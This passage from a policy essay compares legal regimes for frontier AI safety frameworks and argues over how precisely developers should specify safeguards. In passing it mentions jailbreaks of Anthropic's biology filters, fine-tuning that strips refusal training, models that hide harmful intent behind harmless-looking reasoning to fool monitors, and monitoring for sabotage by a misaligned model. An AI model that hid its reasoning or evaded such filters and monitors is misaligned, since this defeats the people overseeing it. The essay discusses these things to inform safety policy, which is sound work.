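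The size of the fine limits this effect, since a company with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 minutes. The publicity from a violation would probably hurt the company more than the fine. Publicity also makes precise promises riskier, because a missed target is easier to report than a dispute about the word "appropriate". OpenAI, for example, responded to the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

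The same incentive is weaker under EU law. The duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act, so a company can't narrow it by removing a sentence from its framework, though a vague framework could still help the company argue that its safeguards were adequate. The maximum fine is also far larger. For the company with $30 billion in revenue, it would be $900 million, or 3%.

Developers can also split their promises between a voluntary framework and a separate compliance document, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If the law treats only the compliance document as the framework, a company could put its most demanding promises in the voluntary document and face no penalty simply for breaking them.

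### What might counter the incentive

SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*. A company that deleted its 1% target would have to explain why, if the change was material. The requirement could improve developers' accounts of their revisions, which Zhu found often left out changes to safeguards. It wouldn't help if a company's first framework was already vague.

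The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This could cover promises in voluntary documents and public announcements. The ban doesn't apply to statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Vague statements are also harder to prove false, as the Wyndham data-security case showed.

The attorney general could instead argue that a very vague framework doesn't meet the law's content requirements. A developer has to describe *how* it applies mitigations, and "we apply appropriate mitigations" arguably doesn't do that. A company might then have to name some safeguards or explain how it chooses them. It is unlikely to have to set a numerical target, because explaining its process also describes how it approaches mitigations.

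An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final law omits this requirement. Developers would still have chosen what the auditors checked, since they wrote the protocols, but an auditor could have reported that a promise was too vague to assess.

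California can also decide how much detail to expect as it implements the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims about risks and about whether the safeguards work.

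That purpose gives California a good reason to ask for more detail. If every framework promised only "robust" protections, SB 53 would produce little evidence for legislators to use, even if companies followed their frameworks exactly.

The Carnegie report also calls the law "a critical first step". California will need stronger institutions for evaluating AI and better information about serious incidents. The report discloses that its contributors' current employers include the state's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some contributors can therefore now influence how the law works in practice, and some work for companies it covers.

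### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The version the legislature first passed required "appropriate safeguards" and banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have applied regardless of what a developer wrote in its framework. The amended law drops the ban and relies on published frameworks instead.

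New York's law is stricter than California's in some other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Through regular contact with companies, this office could press them for clearer descriptions of their safeguards, whereas a prosecutor usually gets involved only after something has gone wrong. The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how much detail the office will expect.

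Illinois also has a framework law, which the Carnegie report describes as inspired by California's SB 53. By August 2026, three states had enacted such statutes, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington. Compliance is easier for developers when states follow the same model, but a weakness in California's approach can then appear in several states at once.

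### Proposals for federal standards

Federal policy has moved towards cooperation with companies. In October 2026, the White House and some of the leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute article, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and supports much of the approach, but finds that it leaves some questions unanswered. As with the standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, companies would have a large say in how demanding the standard was, and outsiders would have no legal remedy if a company ignored a voluntary commitment.

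ARI wants the government to set minimum requirements. Its August blueprint (ARI, 2026) would hold every covered developer's published framework to federal standards "that define adequacy". Independent reviewers would check compliance, and the government would receive confidential information about models that companies use internally. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts that developers have deep technical expertise but argues that they shouldn't set safety standards alone.

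A federal minimum would address California's incentive problem, because a company could no longer reduce its duties by making its framework vaguer. How much it helped would depend on the wording. A standard that defined adequate safeguards as "commensurate with the risk" would put the vague wording in the government's document instead of the company's. A useful minimum would have to specify something like the Code's default security measures, or set a limit on successful attacks.

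The government can be vague too. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers can't tell in advance which safeguards will be enough, which is the same problem outsiders have with frameworks. Published criteria would help companies plan and let the public judge whether the government was treating companies consistently.

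Amodei's November proposals go further on the pace of AI development than on which safeguards a framework should contain. Their five elements are risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and controls on the overall pace of frontier development. None of these headings is a standard for deciding whether safeguards are good enough. Auditors and evaluators would still need such a standard, and legislators could add one, since Amodei calls the proposals an early outline.

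### The regimes compared

| Regime | What must the developer specify about safeguards? | What does the public see? | Who reviews it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, deployment safeguards | A high-level description for each risk tier; full details for each model, but no set target | Summaries where necessary, with sensitive details removed | The AI Office |
| EU Code, security safeguards | The attackers to stop, plus 25 objectives with default measures or explained substitutes | Summaries where necessary, with sensitive details removed | The AI Office; outside security reviewers in some cases |
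| California, SB 53 | How it approaches mitigations, adequacy, standards and weight security | The framework, with permitted redactions | The attorney general enforces it; the Office of Emergency Services receives some risk summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | A description broadly similar to California's | The published framework | The attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
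| White House Joint Commitment | Voluntary commitments, intended to lead to a self-regulatory standard | The joint document | No regulator with power to enforce it |
| ARI's proposal | A framework that meets federal minimum standards for adequacy | The framework; information on internal models stays confidential | Independent reviewers and the federal government |
| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessments and tests; no list of safeguards among its five main elements | Depends on the legislation | Auditors and embedded evaluators |

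## Is there a good case for leaving safeguards unspecified?

A law that forced developers to specify their safeguards exactly could backfire if nobody knows which safeguards are right. Anthropic, which published the first framework, came to believe that some of its commitments were hindering safety.

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to hold competitors to the same standard soon. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, gives a longer account in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which describes the change mainly as a correction of design flaws.

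The second and third reasons explain why a company might not want to make a promise alone, but they don't justify vague wording, because the company can still describe exactly what it thinks the whole industry should do. The case for flexible text depends on four other arguments.

### Nobody yet knows which measures will work

A developer that names a safeguard for a future model has to predict what the model will be able to do and what will contain it. Karnofsky thinks lists of measures make sense only where developers understand the problem fairly well. He considers this at least moderately true of ASL-3 and much less true of higher levels. If a government asked him today which rules would keep the risks low, he would propose something like drug approval, in which each developer has to make the case that its product is safe.

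The Frontier Model Forum describes technical limits that support this view. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but a small amount of retraining may bring it back. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo refusal training. The right combination of safeguards also depends on the model and how the developer releases it. For instance, a model that behaves more reliably might need fewer restrictions on who can use it.

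Critics reply that developers can state their uncertainty instead of leaving safeguards unspecified. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025 and found that none set out a process for estimating probabilities. They want developers to publish estimates of how reliable their safeguards are and how much remaining risk they would accept, then update the figures as they learn more. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, but gives only its authors' views. MIRI (2024) similarly asked that draft US government guidance distinguish what developers can do now from what they hope to do later.

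Defenders of flexible text can answer that an invented number may look more reliable than it is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can use records of how often components have failed, while estimates of AI risk depend mostly on expert judgement. Collman and colleagues accept that the first numbers may be guesses, but they want outsiders to be able to see and dispute them. Their answer is good if the developer also publishes its reasoning, because a number alone would give critics little to examine.

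Lack of knowledge also can't explain all the missing detail, since some developers already publish more exact text than others. Anthropic compares its classifiers with an earlier version. Amazon names its encryption standards, so a developer that says nothing about encryption can't claim that nobody knows what to write. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers, though such companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

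### Fixed lists go out of date

The Frontier Model Forum expects some of today's safeguards to become less effective as researchers develop new ones. One example is monitoring a model's written reasoning, which Google DeepMind's framework mentions as a possible safeguard. The Forum warns that more sophisticated models may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while hiding harmful intent. If a framework required this monitoring by name, the developer might have to keep using it after it had stopped working.

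A commitment can also occupy people who could do more good elsewhere. Karnofsky says that to reach ASL-3 security, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected less glamorous improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. However, the ASL-3 security standard was mainly a goal, and Anthropic chose these measures to meet it. The example shows that a goal can also misdirect effort, even without a fixed list of safeguards.

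Developers can revise their lists, though, and Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. Karnofsky replies that revision is harder than it looks, since he began pushing for version 3.0 of that policy in February 2025 and it took a year. But that revision removed major commitments and reorganised the whole policy. Replacing one monitoring tool with a better one should be much quicker, particularly if the framework explains in advance how the company will do it.

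Under the industry's own guidance, developers can specify safeguards in advance and still revise them later. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, advises developers to describe the measures they plan to apply at each threshold, as far as they can without weakening those measures, and to explain how they will update the framework. Lists of safeguards do become outdated, but developers can address this by dating and updating them, so it is a weak reason to leave them out.

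### Costly promises can distort risk assessment

Suppose a framework requires a company to stop training for two years once a model crosses a threshold. The staff who decide whether the model has crossed it have a strong incentive to conclude that it hasn't. This can sway even honest staff, because the evidence is often ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, but this isn't enough to show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial takes so long that newer models are available before it ends.

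Karnofsky says he felt this pressure himself. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next thresholds. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. This is one insider's account, though he helped develop the original idea of these policies.

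GovAI sees a similar problem with the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. Relying on that clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

However, the pressure Karnofsky describes came from requirements that were very hard to meet and that Anthropic had barely written down. The ASL-3 requirements were much more detailed, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution before establishing that a model needed it. A company can more easily declare a threshold crossed when it knows what it will have to do and can do it. Detail may reduce the distortion, as long as the requirements are achievable.

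Developers face a dilemma when adequate protection is out of reach. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. If it had defined them honestly, the pressure to avoid them would have remained. It instead turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and committed itself to less. GovAI's analysts initially reacted rather negatively, but came to think that openness about these limits was better than promises the company wouldn't keep.

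Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 offers some support for its approach. Under the new policy, the company declared that its research threshold had been met, based on expected progress, and the milder consequences may have made this easier to admit. But this is only one case, and METR thought the models might have crossed the threshold months earlier.

### People can comply with a list without making anything safer

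Karnofsky also warns that staff who find a required safeguard unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. For example, a company might promise to have a second person approve every access to its model weights. An approver who receives 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each and may start approving them unread, but an auditor would still find a signature for every request.

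Collman and colleagues, who want developers to do far more, have a related concern about lists of known dangers. Attackers look for whatever the list misses, so a company that covers 99% of the possible methods of attack might still stop only 1% of attacks.

But vague text doesn't prevent box-ticking either, since a committee can declare safeguards "appropriate" without examining them. A written requirement can also lead to real work, as it did at Anthropic. Karnofsky believes that without something like the ASL-3 standard, the company's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks on weapons topics. Departments with other priorities had to build classifiers into the company's products, deal with complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers could have exemptions, and make sure partners offering the models ran the same classifiers. They cooperated largely because everyone knew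 the company had publicly committed to the goal.

Supporters of flexibility can fairly point out that this standard mainly set a result and let the engineers choose the methods, so it is better evidence for setting targets than for listing methods. Karnofsky concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner may do better by chasing a personal best than a world record.

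The standard would have been more useful if it had said how many hours of jailbreaking effort the safeguards needed to withstand. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader estimated that about ten hours was enough to jailbreak almost any model on a specific question. The reader doubted that the safeguards should be called a success, but acknowledged that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak. Another commenter, whose team had got past Anthropic's biology filters with a more general method, estimated that this took about 40 person-hours and said the company had since fixed the weakness. Both estimates could be right, but the standard gave no threshold to compare them with.

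### Learning and accountability

Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes of a framework, which helps explain the disagreement. A framework can help a company learn by recording its current approach and leaving room to change it. It can also help outsiders hold the company to account by stating commitments they can check. Flexible wording may suit learning, but it undermines accountability. Stelling and colleagues find that current frameworks are better suited to learning, though laws in the EU and California increasingly rely on them for accountability.

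Karnofsky would put less weight on the text of a policy. He hopes companies will compete on the quality of their published risk reports and safety plans, which outsiders can compare. He doesn't think a policy can be detailed enough to make a company safe if nobody there cares about safety. That may be true, but the public can't easily tell which companies have people who care, and nobody can use a risk report published after a decision to find out beforehand what the company was obliged to do.

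Vague text can also make it harder for a company to learn from whether it met a goal, because its own staff may not agree on what the goal was. According to Karnofsky, people disagreed about what Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was for. Some thought it should stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees. In that case, he believes Anthropic would probably have met the standard without the limits on outgoing data.

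### Testing a middle course on insider theft

A developer could combine a fixed target with a list of measures that it is free to change. For theft by an employee, an invented commitment might have three parts:

- **Target:** "Twice a year, an outside team with the access of any one employee will spend 30 days trying to copy a model's weights out of our systems. We will stop it before it removes 1% of the file."
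- **Measures in use on 1 January 2027:** "A second person approves each access to the weights. We limit outgoing data to 10 megabits per second. Employees' computers run only approved software."
- **Record of changes:** "We will publish any change to the target or the measures within 30 days, with our reasons."

Readers can work out how the limit affects the time available to respond. If the weights take up one terabyte, copying 1% of them, or 10 gigabytes, would take about two hours and 13 minutes at the stated limit. The company's security staff would have that long to notice and respond. If the company raised the limit to 100 megabits per second, they would have about 13 minutes.

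This commitment answers the argument that lists go out of date. If the company found a better way to control access, it could immediately replace the second approval and explain why, without changing the target. It could also remove a measure that had become a nuisance, but it would have to defend the decision publicly and still pass the next test. Karnofsky describes a similar effect after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff considered changing something, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He liked this because it discouraged risky changes without forbidding them.

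Under this commitment, the company could also change the target, but it would have to do so publicly. If it stopped trying to guard against authorised employees, for example, it would have to announce this and give its reasons. Anthropic published extensive reasons for version 3.0, as Stelling and colleagues point out, so this is feasible. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same trade-off between fixed and changeable standards for risk thresholds. A fixed standard can hold back a careful developer when competitors do less, while one that moves with the competition can let small increases in risk add up.

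The commitment only partly addresses the worry about box-ticking. The outside team would soon discover an approver who signs everything, so signatures alone wouldn't be enough to pass. But the company might prepare for the team's favourite methods and neglect others. Using a different team each time would make this harder.

It doesn't answer the argument about distorted risk assessment. If the commitment applied only above a capability threshold, and failing the test meant halting training, staff would still have a reason to decide that a model was below the threshold. The company could remove that incentive by applying the commitment to every model, which might be affordable for a limit on outgoing data but not for protection against the most capable states. It could also let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. If the target was unachievable, neither solution would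 change that.

The middle course answers the argument that nobody knows what will work, but only where people can recognise success. Success is easy to recognise with theft, because the team either gets the data out or doesn't. It is much harder with sabotage by a misaligned model. Testers can plant examples of sabotage and count how many a monitor catches, but they don't know how closely these resemble what such a model would do.

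For such a safeguard, the developer could say openly that it has no reliable target yet and commit to things it does control. GovAI suggests committing to minimum staffing or investment for safety goals, and to board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Outsiders could check whether the company had provided the staff and obtained the approval, but they wouldn't know whether its monitoring would catch a model trying to sabotage its work.
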